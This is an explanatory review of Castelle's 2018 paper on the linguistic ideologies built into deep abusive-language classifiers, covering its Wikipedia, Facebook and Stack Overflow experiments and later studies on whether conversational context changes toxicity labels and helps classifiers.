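# Michael Castelle's "The Linguistic Ideologies of Deep Abusive Language Classification" (2018)

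## What is the paper, and what beliefs about language does it find in abuse classifiers?

Michael Castelle's *The Linguistic Ideologies of Deep Abusive Language Classification* is a paper about abuse classifiers, the programs that label or score online text as abusive, toxic or offensive. It appeared in the proceedings of the Second Workshop on Abusive Language Online, held in Brussels on 31 October 2018 alongside a conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Castelle draws on linguistic anthropology, the study of language as part of social life, to argue that these programs and their datasets embody beliefs about language that NLP researchers need to recognize. The main one is that a sentence has the same meaning in every context.

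Castelle works at the Centre for Interdisciplinary Methodologies at the University of Warwick and has a computer science degree from Brown University and a doctorate in sociology from the University of Chicago. Castelle's Warwick staff page also lists work as a software developer on products including 3D animation tools and online role-playing games. The paper accordingly combines critique with engineering. Castelle trained neural networks on comments from Wikipedia, Facebook and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to see where the networks fail.

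The paper opens with Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Senate on 10 April 2018. He said hate speech was one of the hardest problems for AI because it is "very linguistically nuanced", and predicted that tools could handle some of the nuances within five to ten years. Castelle takes the word "nuance" to imply a comparison with computer vision, as if a program could recognize a sentence's shade of meaning in isolation, the way it recognizes a shape in a photograph. Zuckerberg need not have meant that, since nuance can also depend on who is talking to whom. But his testimony leads Castelle to ask whether detecting hate speech requires only better pattern recognition on a bigger dataset, or also long immersion in the communities where people use the expressions.

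### How a classifier learns, and what a speech act is

An abuse classifier learns from many thousands of comments that human raters have marked as abusive or not. The raters' judgement of a comment is its gold label. The program turns a comment into numbers, computes a score, and adjusts its internal parameters slightly to bring the score closer to the gold label. After many rounds, it can score comments it wasn't trained on.

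The program represents each word with an embedding, a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to occur near that word. Words with similar uses therefore get similar lists. Castelle's networks used static embeddings, meaning that each word had the same list of 300 numbers in every sentence.

Researchers grade a classifier against the gold labels, which they treat as correct. Precision is the share of flagged comments that the raters also marked abusive. Recall is the share of comments the raters marked abusive that the classifier also flags. F1 combines precision P and recall R in a single figure, 2PR/(P + R). If raters marked 100 comments as abusive and the classifier flags 80, including 60 of those 100, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67.

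Castelle's objection to this set-up starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) separated several things that happen when someone speaks. Suppose an employee arrives an hour late and the manager says, "You're early today." The locution is the sentence with its literal meaning, a remark about the time. The illocution is what the manager does in saying it, which is to issue a rebuke. The perlocution is the effect: the employee apologizes, or sulks, or laughs. Somebody who had only the words would take them for a pleasantry. (The first published version of the paper described illocution as the intention of the person addressed; Castelle later corrected this to the speaker's intended action.)

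Pragmatics is the study of how meaning depends on the situation in which someone says something. Metapragmatics concerns words or other signs that comment on how people are using language, as when someone asks "Was that meant as an insult?" or flags a comment as rude.

Castelle uses Austin's terms to compare NLP to a position in law. He takes from the philosophers Jennifer Hornsby and Rae Langton the idea that a free speech absolutist treats speech as locution only, leaving out what speakers do with words and what the words bring about. A dataset of comments separated from their conversations and consequences leaves out much the same things, whatever its makers think about free speech. Some of the thinkers Castelle cites disagree sharply over regulation. Judith Butler held that words can injure but opposed legal regulation, on the grounds that the gap between an act of speech and its effects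 lets the target take a slur and give it a new meaning. Lisa Schwartzman objected that Butler had left out social power, and that people reclaim a slur only through an active political response to oppression. They disagree about speakers, targets and power, which a dataset of isolated comments does not record.

### What a language ideology is

A language ideology is a set of beliefs that a group holds about what language is and how it works, shaped by the group's position in society. People who believe that some dialect "has no grammar," for example, are also ranking its speakers. Castelle takes the term from a 1994 survey article by Kathryn Woolard and Bambi Schieffelin, and adds Woolard's later point that "ideology" is not an insult here. An ideology in this sense comes from the experience or interests of people in a particular social position, and it may or may not serve a struggle for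 power.

By the same definition, linguistic anthropologists' own view that meaning depends on context is also an ideology, so the word does not imply that NLP is wrong. In *Language Ideology Revisited* (2020), the linguistic anthropologist Jillian Cavanaugh, who studied under Schieffelin, recalls that when young researchers went into the field, they found language ideologies everywhere and had to ask how much the concept could explain if everything fell under it. Students now say "that's a language ideology" as though that settled the matter. Castelle therefore has to go beyond naming the beliefs and show how they affect a classifier.

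NLP took shape in the 1950s, and Castelle traces the field's beliefs about language to word-by-word machine translation and Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. Chomsky held that children hear too little language to learn it from examples alone, so they must have an innate language faculty containing a grammar that could in principle list every valid sentence. Statistical methods later introduced a different view, in which a program adjusts itself to fit inputs and their correct outputs. Castelle calls this "arguably behaviorist", after the psychologists who explained behaviour through stimulus and response.

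These are rival accounts of how people acquire language, but from an anthropologist's standpoint they both study sentences already removed from the situations they came from. Meanwhile, sociolinguists such as William Labov had tied differences in speech to social class, and linguistic anthropologists had studied how people create and change the context of their own talk as they speak.

The behaviorist label fits newer systems less well. Schneider (2022) explains in *Multilingualism and AI* that language models now learn largely from unlabelled text, by calculating which words go together. But developers usually still train such a model on gold labels to turn it into an abuse classifier, so Castelle's description holds for the step where the classifier learns what counts as abuse.

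### Referentialist, performative and personalist beliefs

To identify the particular beliefs at work, Castelle relies on the anthropologist Jane Hill, mainly her book *The Everyday Language of White Racism* (2008; second edition 2025).

The referentialist ideology is the belief that words have stable meanings and that language exists to convey information. Hodges (2015), in *Ideologies of Language and Race in US Media Discourse*, explains it through the image of words as containers that a speaker packs with meaning and a listener unpacks. A static embedding is close to a literal version of this, because it gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Rating comments in isolation applies the same belief to whole sentences, since a rater can judge a comment this way only if its meaning is contained in its words.

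Castelle sees the belief most fully in the shared task, a competition in which teams build classifiers for the same labelled dataset and try to get the best score. The teams assume that each comment has a true meaning, which its label records, and compete to recover it. Castelle applies anthropology to the researchers themselves, describing them as a "language community", Michael Silverstein's term for people who orient themselves to common norms about what expressions denote.

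The point about embeddings is now dated. In the same year as the workshop, Google released BERT, a language model in which the numbers representing a word depend on the words around it. Schneider lists BERT and the GPT series among the models that displaced older techniques. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of users of the forum 4chan who adopted "skypes" as a code word for a slur against Jews. A static embedding always places "skypes" near words about video calls, while a model like BERT can represent it differently when the next word is a verb of killing.

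That addresses the criticism that NLP treats word meanings as fixed, but not the criticism about sentences, because the "surrounding text" of a stand-alone comment is only the rest of the comment. The model represents "You're early today" the same way whether the employee was early or late. If the dataset contains the earlier messages, a developer can supply some of the missing conversational context by adding them to the input. Community context (the norms, history and relationships that members of a forum know and outsiders do not) is harder to supply because much of it never appears in any message. A better model also doesn't change a gold label assigned by a rater who saw the comment alone.

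The performative ideology is the belief that speaking is a form of action, so saying certain words itself does harm. Castelle finds it in the legal scholar Mari Matsuda's work on racist speech. If words are actions and some of those actions are violent, a state can regulate the violent ones without violating free speech. This belief draws attention to slurs, which are also what classifiers detect most easily.

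In the personalist ideology, an utterance means what its speaker believes or intends. Hill (2003), in *Linguistic Ideology, White Racism, and the Agony of Trent Lott*, describes it as placing the source of meaning in an "intentional core" inside the individual. The phrase "hate speech" suggests this view, since it names an emotion in the speaker. The word "toxic" instead presents abuse as a pollutant in a shared environment. Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues used the word in their work on personal attacks among Wikipedia editors, and Castelle connects it to ideas of contamination and taboo, in the tradition of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. The metaphor suits a company that handles millions of comments, because the company can filter out a pollutant without asking who released it or why.

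### Why covert racism escapes

Castelle bases much of his case on a passage from Hill's book. Hill argues that the referentialist ideology helps most people recognize stereotypes as racist, because a stereotype is a claim about a group. The performative ideology helps them recognize slurs. Other talk spreads the same ideas without stereotypes or slurs, and it may do more to keep racism going because few people notice it.

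One of Hill's cases is mock Spanish, white English speakers' joking use of Spanish or Spanish-sounding phrases such as "no problemo". Hill's *Language, Race, and White Public Space* argues that such phrases directly present the speaker as an appealing person and indirectly reproduce highly negative stereotypes of Latinos. Another case is the remark that lost Senator Trent Lott the Republican leadership in the Senate. At Strom Thurmond's hundredth birthday party in 2002, Lott said that his state was proud to have voted for Thurmond for president, and that the country would have avoided "all these problems" if it had done the same. The remark contains no slur and makes no statement about any racial group, so a listener has to know that Thurmond ran as a segregationist in 1948 to recognize what is wrong with it.

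Hodges found that American television news also treated slurs as the test of racism. After the neighbourhood watch volunteer George Zimmerman shot the Black teenager Trayvon Martin in 2012, the networks gave much attention to whether Zimmerman had uttered a slur that night, because a slur would have been evidence of a racist mind. The coverage tended to neglect questions about how police and other institutions treat Black victims.

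Raters who share the common view of what racism looks like will label mock Spanish as harmless, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same. This failure won't lower its precision or recall, which are the only figures researchers normally report.

Hill's account doesn't mean that a platform should delete "no problemo". She describes an effect that builds up over countless conversations, while moderators act on comments one at a time. Covert racism is good evidence that the gold labels leave something out, but weaker evidence that a moderation system should account for it.

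### What counts as hate speech

Castelle also doubts that the categories have clear boundaries for a classifier to find, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Brown. According to Brown's *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017), the term "hate speech" probably entered use in April 1988 at a Hofstra University conference where Matsuda spoke. For Matsuda, it meant at its core a racist insult. People now apply it to much that is neither racist nor an insult, and any list meant to define it soon turns out to omit something that ordinary speakers would call hate speech.

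Brown concludes that "hate speech" is a family-resemblance concept, in Ludwig Wittgenstein's sense. Wittgenstein's example was "game". Chess, football and patience have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities, yet people use the word without trouble.

Castelle thinks this helps explain why raters find hate speech so hard to label consistently. Waseem and colleagues collected figures that fit this explanation. For harassment, offensive language and hate speech, agreement between raters was roughly 0.60 to 0.80 on a scale that corrects for chance. For cyberbullying, which has an identifiable victim, raters in one study reached 93 percent agreement, though on a different measure.

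But Brown's analysis only partly supports Castelle. On the family-resemblance account, people learn a concept from examples ("this and similar things"), much as a classifier does. Unlike a classifier, they also learn by taking part, correcting others and being corrected. Brown adds that the account applies mainly to the ordinary concept. Specific legal concepts need clear boundaries, because courts must apply them. A platform's rules are closer to a legal code than to everyday usage, and a company can stipulate what it will remove. Waseem and colleagues report conflicting findings on whether detailed guidelines help raters apply such rules consistently.

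### Is implicit abuse in the text?

In response to this disorder, Waseem and colleagues proposed sorting abuse by whether it is directed at a particular person or entity or generalized to a group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. "Go kill yourself" is directed and explicit. "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" is directed and implicit. A slur against a whole people is generalized and explicit, while "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" is generalized and implicit. These distinctions help with detection, since a program can look for usernames and proper nouns to find directed abuse and for keywords to find explicit abuse. Waseem and colleagues had fewer suggestions for detecting implicit abuse.

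Castelle objects to the hope that machine learning will eventually "capture" implicit abuse, as though it lay deeper in the sentence. He links this hope to speech-act theory, which has long been criticized for giving too much attention to formulas such as "I now pronounce you man and wife", in which the words name the act they perform. In most speech acts, the words don't name the act, and listeners work out what is going on from cues in the situation. The anthropologist Asif Agha describes an indirect speech act as one in which the literal content of the words diagrams what is happening between the people involved "without describing it".

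One example in Waseem and colleagues' table is a comment calling another person's intelligence breathtaking, with six exclamation marks. It was a sarcastic reply to a beauty pageant contestant's poor answer, but the same words under a recording of a brilliant lecture would be praise. The abuse lies in the relation between the comment and what it answers, so no analysis of the comment alone can establish whether it is abusive. A model may still classify this comment correctly, since gushing praise with six exclamation marks is often sarcastic, but it will then misclassify sincere praise written the same way.

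Castelle would like NLP to follow the study of politeness, in which linguists looked first at words, then at conversations, and then at power. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's standard 1987 account concentrated on the surface form of polite expressions. In the 1990s, Jonathan Culpeper's work on impoliteness also considered how the interaction unfolded. Sara Mills later argued that people in dominant positions decide what behaviour counts as impolite.

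NLP researchers may not have fully held these beliefs. Castelle concedes in a parenthesis that they commonly know their data once had a richer context. In 2012, William Warner and Julia Hirschberg acknowledged the limits of using isolated comments, but argued that stereotyped expressions would still make hate speech recognizable. Zeerak Waseem and colleagues went further a year before Castelle's paper, at the first workshop in the same series. They wrote that implicit abuse is harder to judge without context, that embeddings might fail on words like "skypes", and that researchers might need information from outside the text, including the characteristics of the people involved. They seem to have questioned the assumption that a sentence can be understood on its own. Waseem also co-edited the volume in which Castelle's criticism appeared.

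The argument is stronger as a claim about NLP's tools than about what researchers believe, and Castelle sometimes makes it that way, writing that the field's techniques may be "material embodiments" of the ideologies. A researcher can know that context matters and still download a file with one column for the comment and one for the label. Such files could also exist for a practical reason, since isolated comments are quicker to rate and easier to share than whole conversations. Castelle does not try to separate the two explanations, although they call for different remedies. Researchers who changed their outlook would still need money to pay raters to read whole threads.

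## What did the paper's experiments find, and what do they prove?

The results depend heavily on who labelled the comments. Castelle trained the same two neural networks on three datasets of comments, from Wikipedia, Facebook and Stack Overflow. Raters who took no part in the conversations labelled the Wikipedia and Facebook comments afterwards, while the Stack Overflow labels are flags that the site's users raised while reading. The networks found about three-quarters of the offensive comments from Wikipedia but only about a fifth of those from Stack Overflow. Castelle concludes that such networks do poorly when a comment's offensiveness depends on its context.

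### The three datasets

The Wikipedia dataset has about 160,000 comments and comes from a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The comments were posted on talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another. Raters could mark a comment as toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful toward an identity. To make the datasets comparable, Castelle merged these labels into a single "offensive" category, which covers 10.2 percent of the comments.

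Castelle's source for the data, *Ex Machina* (2016) by Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, describes how paid crowd-workers labelled a closely related set of Wikipedia comments. At least ten workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement. Wulczyn and colleagues also built classifiers that used only the text of a comment. They left out the discussion and the commenter's history so that editors and journalists could test a classifier by typing in examples, and so that it could work outside Wikipedia. These practical reasons for ignoring context don't depend on a referentialist ideology.

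The Facebook data contain 15,000 posts and comments in English, many of them mixed with Hindi. Raters labeled each one overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or not aggressive. Castelle merged the two aggressive categories, which together make up 58 percent of the data. Covert aggression was more common than overt aggression, with 4,240 comments compared to 2,708 in the training data, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Text Representation Schemes on Multilingual Social Web* (2019).

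Four doctoral students in linguistics labelled the comments, according to Kumar, Reganti and colleagues' *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data* (2018). The students also had to judge whether a comment attacked, defended or encouraged an earlier one, which is hard to do without seeing the earlier one. Kumar and colleagues don't state whether the students saw it, so Castelle's claim that these raters judged stand-alone comments is uncertain. Castelle made that claim only for Wikipedia in the first version of his paper. In the second version, he extended it to Facebook, added citations for both datasets and dropped hedges such as "as far as we can tell". Both versions report the same results.

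The workshop's organizers compiled the Stack Overflow data with the company. Only one accepted paper used them, according to the preface to the proceedings, *Second Workshop on Abusive Language Online* (2018). Users had flagged 525,085 comments as off topic, obsolete, too chatty, rude or offensive, or otherwise objectionable, including 57,841 as "rude or offensive." Castelle added a million unflagged comments and counted everything without a "rude or offensive" flag as normal, which makes 3.8 percent of the set offensive. Nearly a third of the "normal" comments had therefore been flagged for another reason, and some of those may well have been rude.

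Castelle calls the flags metapragmatic because a flag is a remark on how somebody has spoken. The person who flags a comment can see the question, the answers and the earlier comments, and the flag can get the comment removed. Raters label Wikipedia comments for researchers after the discussion is over, and their labels don't get comments removed.

Abuse is much rarer on the live sites than in these datasets. Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in 0.9 percent of a random sample of Wikipedia comments, and added comments by blocked users to get more examples of attacks. In the original Stack Overflow data, about 0.4 percent of comments had a "rude or offensive" flag. A classifier used on the live sites would see many more harmless comments for each abusive one, so its precision would be lower than in a test like Castelle's.

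### The networks and their scores

Both networks start from static word embeddings computed from Wikipedia text, and their only input is at most 100 words of a comment. The convolutional neural network (CNN) slides a five-word window along the comment and keeps the strongest signals, which suits it to finding slurs and swear phrases. The other network uses gated recurrent units (GRUs). It processes the comment word by word in both directions, updating a running summary, and its gates control how much of the old summary to keep. This helps it pick up patterns that stretch across a sentence.

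Castelle tested them on 3,000 comments each from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, and 601 from Facebook. Castelle published all the figures below except those in the last column, which are calculated from precision and recall.

| Test data | Network | Precision, offensive | Recall, offensive | Precision, normal | Recall, normal | "F1 (micro)" as published | Mean of the two classes' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
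| Wikipedia (327 offensive, 2,673 normal) | CNN | .74 | .76 | .97 | .97 | .86 | .86 |
| | GRU | .83 | .76 | .97 | .98 | .89 | .88 |
| Facebook (354 offensive, 247 normal) | CNN | .77 | .73 | .64 | .70 | .71 | .71 |
| | GRU | .75 | .85 | .73 | .59 | .73 | .72 |
| Stack Overflow (114 offensive, 2,886 normal) | CNN | .56 | .19 | .97 | .99 | .68 | .63 |
| | GRU | .59 | .22 | .97 | .99 | .69 | .65 |

The choice of dataset affects the results far more than the choice of network, which matters little. Castelle argues that the scarcity of offensive comments can't explain the poor result on Stack Overflow, because they are a small minority in the Wikipedia data too. This argument is only partly convincing, since offensive comments are nearly three times as common in the Wikipedia data. The embeddings may also suit Wikipedia's comments better than programmers' shorthand.

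The column headed "F1 (micro)" has the wrong name. Micro-averaging pools the decisions about both classes before computing a score. When every comment gets exactly one label, each mistake counts once as a false alarm for one class and once as a miss for the other. Micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 then all equal accuracy, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains. For the CNN on Stack Overflow, accuracy is (0.19 × 114 + 0.99 × 2,886) / 3,000, or about 0.96, while the table has 0.68. (An accuracy of 0.96 is no achievement here. A program that called every comment normal would match it.)

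The published figures give the two classes equal weight, as a macro average does. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found researchers using two formulas for macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, which gives 0.63 and 0.65 for Stack Overflow. The other averages precision and recall across the classes before combining them, which gives 0.67 and 0.68. Castelle's figures, 0.68 and 0.69, match neither pair exactly. In every row, the published figure matches the plain mean of the four figures to its left. For example, (0.56 + 0.19 + 0.97 + 0.99) / 4 is 0.68.

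The correction doesn't change Castelle's conclusion. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the classes' F1 scores, and on that measure the gap between Wikipedia and Stack Overflow is slightly wider than in the published column.

### Where the networks and the users disagreed

To find out why recall was so low, Castelle looked at the predictions for 9,000 Stack Overflow comments. Users had flagged 355 of them as rude or offensive. Both networks caught 52 of these and one network caught another 22, which leaves 281, or 79 percent, that both missed. (The paper gives 75 percent, but its three shares then add up to only 96.)

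Castelle took 100 of the missed comments and asked three raters whether they considered them offensive. Only 11 were considered offensive by at least two of the three. The other 89 included "please post code, not screenshots", "the phrase is 'want to'" and "you sir, deserve an unlimited amount of upvotes for that comment".

All the networks also classified as offensive 23 comments that nobody had flagged. Castelle judged only two clearly harmless: a line of code and a burst of swearing from a user thanking somebody. Most of the rest were openly rude ("teach him instead of being a dick"), and a few, such as "no shit sherlock", could be offensive in some contexts. Castelle infers that the networks' precision was mediocre mainly because users often don't flag rude comments. On Wikipedia, most of the errors came from unconventional spelling, and only a few of the missed comments seemed to need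 context.

The figures allow a rough estimate, which Castelle doesn't make, of how the networks would have scored against outsiders' labels. Both networks classified the same 75 comments as offensive, of which 52 had been flagged and 23 had not. Measured against the flags, that is a precision of 69 percent. If outsiders would object to all 52 flagged comments and to the 21 unflagged ones that Castelle didn't consider harmless, the precision rises to 73 out of 75, or 97 percent.

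Recall changes more. Both networks caught 52 of the 355 flagged comments, or 15 percent. If the sample of 100 is representative, outsiders would call 11 percent of the 281 comments that both missed offensive, or about 31. Adding the 73 offensive comments that both caught gives a total of 104, so recall would be 70 percent, close to the 76 percent on Wikipedia. This estimate leaves out the 22 comments that only one network caught. If all 22 were offensive and counted as missed, recall would be 58 percent.

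A bigger uncertainty is how many offensive comments nobody flagged and neither network detected. The Wikipedia recall figure includes such comments, because raters there judged every comment, but the estimate for Stack Overflow leaves them out. Stack Overflow's own study, *Welcome Wagon* (2018), gives some idea of their number. In it, 57 employees rated 3,992 comments, and a majority vote classed 0.3 percent as abusive and 7.4 percent as unwelcoming. If 0.3 percent of the remaining comments in Castelle's sample were offensive, there would be about 26 additional misses, and the recall estimate would drop from 70 percent to 56 percent. If outsiders also objected to everything unwelcoming, there would be more than 600 additional misses, and recall would fall below 10 percent. The networks do nearly as well on Stack Overflow as on Wikipedia only if "offensive" means clearly abusive.

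### Missing context or bad flags?

Castelle argues that the 89 harmless-looking comments offended through what they implied in the conversation, or by breaching Stack Overflow's norms. Correcting someone's grammar can be a put-down, and praise can be sarcastic. But the three raters never saw the conversations, and Castelle didn't train a network that took them as input. The result would be the same if users had flagged the comments carelessly or by mistake. Showing the raters the surrounding messages would help separate the two explanations, and later researchers have run experiments of that kind.

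Stack Overflow's research offers some support for Castelle. The employees in the 2018 study saw whole comment threads, and the typical comments they found unwelcoming included "The code you posted cannot yield this result," which is much like the request for code instead of screenshots. Later that year, Stack Overflow (2018) extended the exercise to 525 moderators, registered users and volunteers, who made 253,807 ratings of comments shown in their threads. Employees found the most comments unwelcoming, followed by moderators, registered users, and people who had volunteered to help make the site more welcoming. The pattern held when the company compared groups that had seen the same comments. Since everyone saw the threads, the difference probably comes from community context, although employees might also have been looking harder for problems on their own site.

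The company's figures also show that one person's judgement is unreliable. Agreement among the employees was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, while social scientists look for about 0.8, and Stack Overflow found even lower agreement among moderators and among registered users. People who know the site and can see the thread often disagree about whether a comment is unwelcoming, so a flag is weak evidence that the context made the comment unwelcoming.

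Some flags had little to do with offence. In 2020, two of the company's developers, Punyon and Montrose, reported in *The Unfriendly Robot* that users had flagged even innocuous comments such as "Thank you" as offensive. In the site's early years, developers had used the flagging system for bulk cleanup. Moderators reviewed the flags and rejected about a quarter, but sometimes accepted one because the comment deserved removal for another reason.

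Castelle describes a different procedure, in which a comment was removed automatically after a few users flagged it. The preface to the proceedings calls the data "moderated comments", and *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2026) reports that human moderators had confirmed the "rude or offensive" label in a successor dataset from 2020. If moderators had also checked Castelle's data, it would contain fewer outright mistakes, but it would still include comments that they removed for other reasons.

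Castelle is also inconsistent about whose judgement to trust. Castelle concludes that users knew better than the raters about the 89 flagged comments, because the raters saw only the words. Yet Castelle also reads only the words of the 23 unflagged comments, and concludes that users should have flagged most of them. Context can make a rude comment friendly as well as a polite one offensive. The different treatment has some justification, since a missing flag may only mean that nobody bothered. Moderators removed 0.105 percent of comments after an offensive flag, while the median rater outside the company found 3.5 percent unfriendly. Punyon and Montrose decided that this 33-fold difference was too large to dismiss and that users were probably underflagging.

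Low recall may also be partly due to the threshold, the score above which a network labels a comment offensive. In 2018, Punyon and Montrose trained a text-only classifier on all the comments that users had flagged as offensive and an equal number of random ones. It was 85 percent accurate on an evenly split test set, so it caught at least 70 percent of the flagged comments. It had advantages over Castelle's networks, including a language model adapted to Stack Overflow and a "normal" class that excluded comments users had flagged for other reasons. It also had a threshold suited to balanced data. If it was equally accurate on both classes, its precision on Castelle's mixture would be about 18 percent. Castelle gives one pair of precision and recall figures for each network, so readers can't tell how many more comments a lower threshold would have caught.

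A measure called AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen offensive comment above a randomly chosen normal one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common offensive comments are. The Stack Overflow classifier reached 0.93, and Wulczyn and colleagues' best text-only classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia reached 0.97. The models and labels differ, but these scores are much closer together than Castelle's recall figures. The wording of a comment is apparently a good predictor of whether Stack Overflow's users will flag it, even if outsiders see nothing offensive in it. A network trained on enough flags can therefore learn some of a community's norms without access to any conversations.

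Stack Overflow began using its classifier in July 2019 to propose flags for moderators to review. At first, moderators accepted 44 percent of the classifier's flags and 60 percent of those from human users. After the company retrained the classifier, they accepted 73 percent of its flags and 64 percent of users' flags. Punyon and Montrose didn't think the classifier could recognize new forms of unfriendliness, and they asked users to keep flagging.

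## Does seeing the conversation change what counts as abuse, and does it help classifiers?

Castelle's raters judged the Stack Overflow comments without their conversations. When later researchers showed raters the earlier messages, between 5 and 13 percent of the labels changed. Giving the same messages to a classifier has helped much less, usually by a few points and sometimes not at all. This may be because context changes how people judge some comments, but the training data contains too few of those comments for a classifier to learn how to use the context.

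### What raters do with the earlier messages

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia talk pages to two separate groups of crowd-workers. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the discussion title and the parent comment, the one being answered. "Great argument!" looks friendly until one reads the parent, which calls somebody "inherently stupid". Three people in each group judged each comment, and their rounded average became the label. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. Nine of these were labeled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

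The 5.2 percent figure is small because most talk-page comments are harmless with or without context. Context mattered much more for the toxic comments, which are the ones a classifier is meant to find. Raters who saw the context found 16 of them, nine of which had looked harmless to the other group. A program that perfectly reproduced the context-free labels would therefore agree with the in-context labels 94.8 percent of the time but find only seven of the 16 toxic comments.

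These numbers are very small, and a 95 percent confidence interval for nine out of 16 runs from about 30 to 80 percent. Different people also rated the comments in the two conditions, so a few labels would probably have changed even if neither group had seen the context. A second group rating the comments without context would have shown how many, but Pavlopoulos and colleagues didn't have one.

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, ran a much larger test with 8,018 tweets, each with at least one earlier tweet in its thread. Crowd-workers labelled the tweets with the earlier messages in view, and about three months later the same pool labelled them in isolation. They called 18 percent abusive in isolation and 10 percent in context. One tweet, "I'm fucking hanging up now", followed by a click, is a joke in reply to somebody who was planning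 an angry phone call.

Swearing accounts for much of the difference. Menini and colleagues measured the association between profanity and the "abusive" label on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.77 when raters saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw it in context. Raters who saw only the tweet were largely reacting to swear words. This resembles the performative ideology, although those raters had little else to judge by.

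When annotators saw the earlier messages, they labeled 12 percent of tweets with one earlier message as abusive, and 6 percent of those with six or more. Part of this difference is unrelated to context, because annotators also labeled fewer tweets from the longest threads as abusive when they saw them in isolation (14 percent, against 20 percent for the shortest threads). Compared with labeling in isolation, context reduced the number of abusive labels by 42 percent in the shortest threads and 56 percent in the longest.

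Some of the changed labels were mistakes. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia re-examined the 1,070 tweets whose label had changed. One of the three judged that context had determined the label in 55 percent of them, that the raters had been wrong in one round or the other in 31 percent, and that the tweet was unclear either way in 14 percent. By this count, context mattered for about 590 tweets, or 7 percent of the whole set.

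### Why the results went in opposite directions

Seeing the context made raters judge the Wikipedia comments more abusive and the tweets less abusive. Menini and colleagues attribute this to the different setting, since the Wikipedia raters saw only one earlier comment and a title. The mix of comments probably matters more. Only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments looked abusive without context, so context could remove an abusive label from those 11 at most, while it could add one to any of the other 239.

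In the published totals, 1,070 tweets changed label and the number labelled abusive fell by 672, so 871 tweets lost the abusive label and 199 gained it.

| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or toxic in isolation | 11 of 250 | 1,472 of 8,018 |
| Abusive or toxic in context | 16 of 250 | 800 of 8,018 |
| Looked abusive, harmless in context | 4 of 11 (36%) | 871 of 1,472 (59%) |
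| Looked harmless, abusive in context | 9 of 239 (4%) | 199 of 6,546 (3%) |

A message that looked harmless on its own was about equally likely to be labelled abusive in context on Twitter and on Wikipedia. If the tweets' labels had changed at Wikipedia's rates, about 535 tweets would have lost the abusive label and 250 would have gained it, so the abusive share would still have fallen. A larger proportion of abusive-looking messages lost the label in context on Twitter than on Wikipedia, which fits with friends swearing at each other on Twitter, but the Wikipedia proportion is based on 11 comments, too few to establish a difference.

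The instructions may also have affected the ratings. Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed in early trials that raters ignored the context, so they added a question about whether the parent comment was more or less toxic than the reply. The question got raters to read the parent comment, but it may also have made them more alert to toxicity.

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), which showed raters 10,000 posts from an existing dataset together with the parent post. Compared with ratings made without context, the share of raters who found a post toxic fell for 24.3 percent of posts and rose for 9.6 percent. The researchers describe this as consistent with the 2020 study, although the labels in that study had moved in the opposite direction. They also used ten raters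 without context but only five with it. A stray "toxic" vote is more likely among ten people than among five, so some scores would have dropped by chance. With yes-or-no labels, 5.3 percent of posts changed, almost the same as on Wikipedia.

### Giving the thread to a classifier

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then collected labels for 20,000 more Wikipedia comments, half of them rated in context. They trained several classifiers with and without the parent comment and tested them against in-context labels. BERT had an AUC of about 0.73 whether or not it received the parent. Perspective, Google's public toxicity classifier, went from 0.79 to 0.82 when they joined the parent to the comment, but the gain was not statistically significant.

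The experiment could hardly have detected a modest benefit from context, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments rated in context were toxic. Each test used a fifth of the comments, including about 30 toxic ones, and a classifier trained on in-context labels had about 90 toxic comments to learn from. If context decides half of such cases, the classifier had only about 45 examples from which to learn all the ways an earlier message can change the meaning of a later one.

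The results for tweets look worse. BERT's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.893 for tweets in isolation and about 0.76 with context. Abusive tweets were rarer in the set with context, so Menini and colleagues repeated the test with equal numbers of abusive and of harmless tweets in both sets, and the gap remained. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites their study as evidence that added context often has no effect or makes classification worse.

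It isn't good evidence for that, because the labels changed along with the input. The classifier without context had to reproduce context-free labels, which a list of swear words can predict fairly well, while the classifier with context had to reproduce the harder in-context labels. Menini and colleagues don't report how a classifier that saw only the tweet would have done on the harder labels, but the totals in the table give a rough idea. A program that reproduced every context-free label would score an F1 of 0.53 for the abusive class on the in-context labels. BERT with context reached between 0.55 and 0.57, so context may have helped a little or made no difference.

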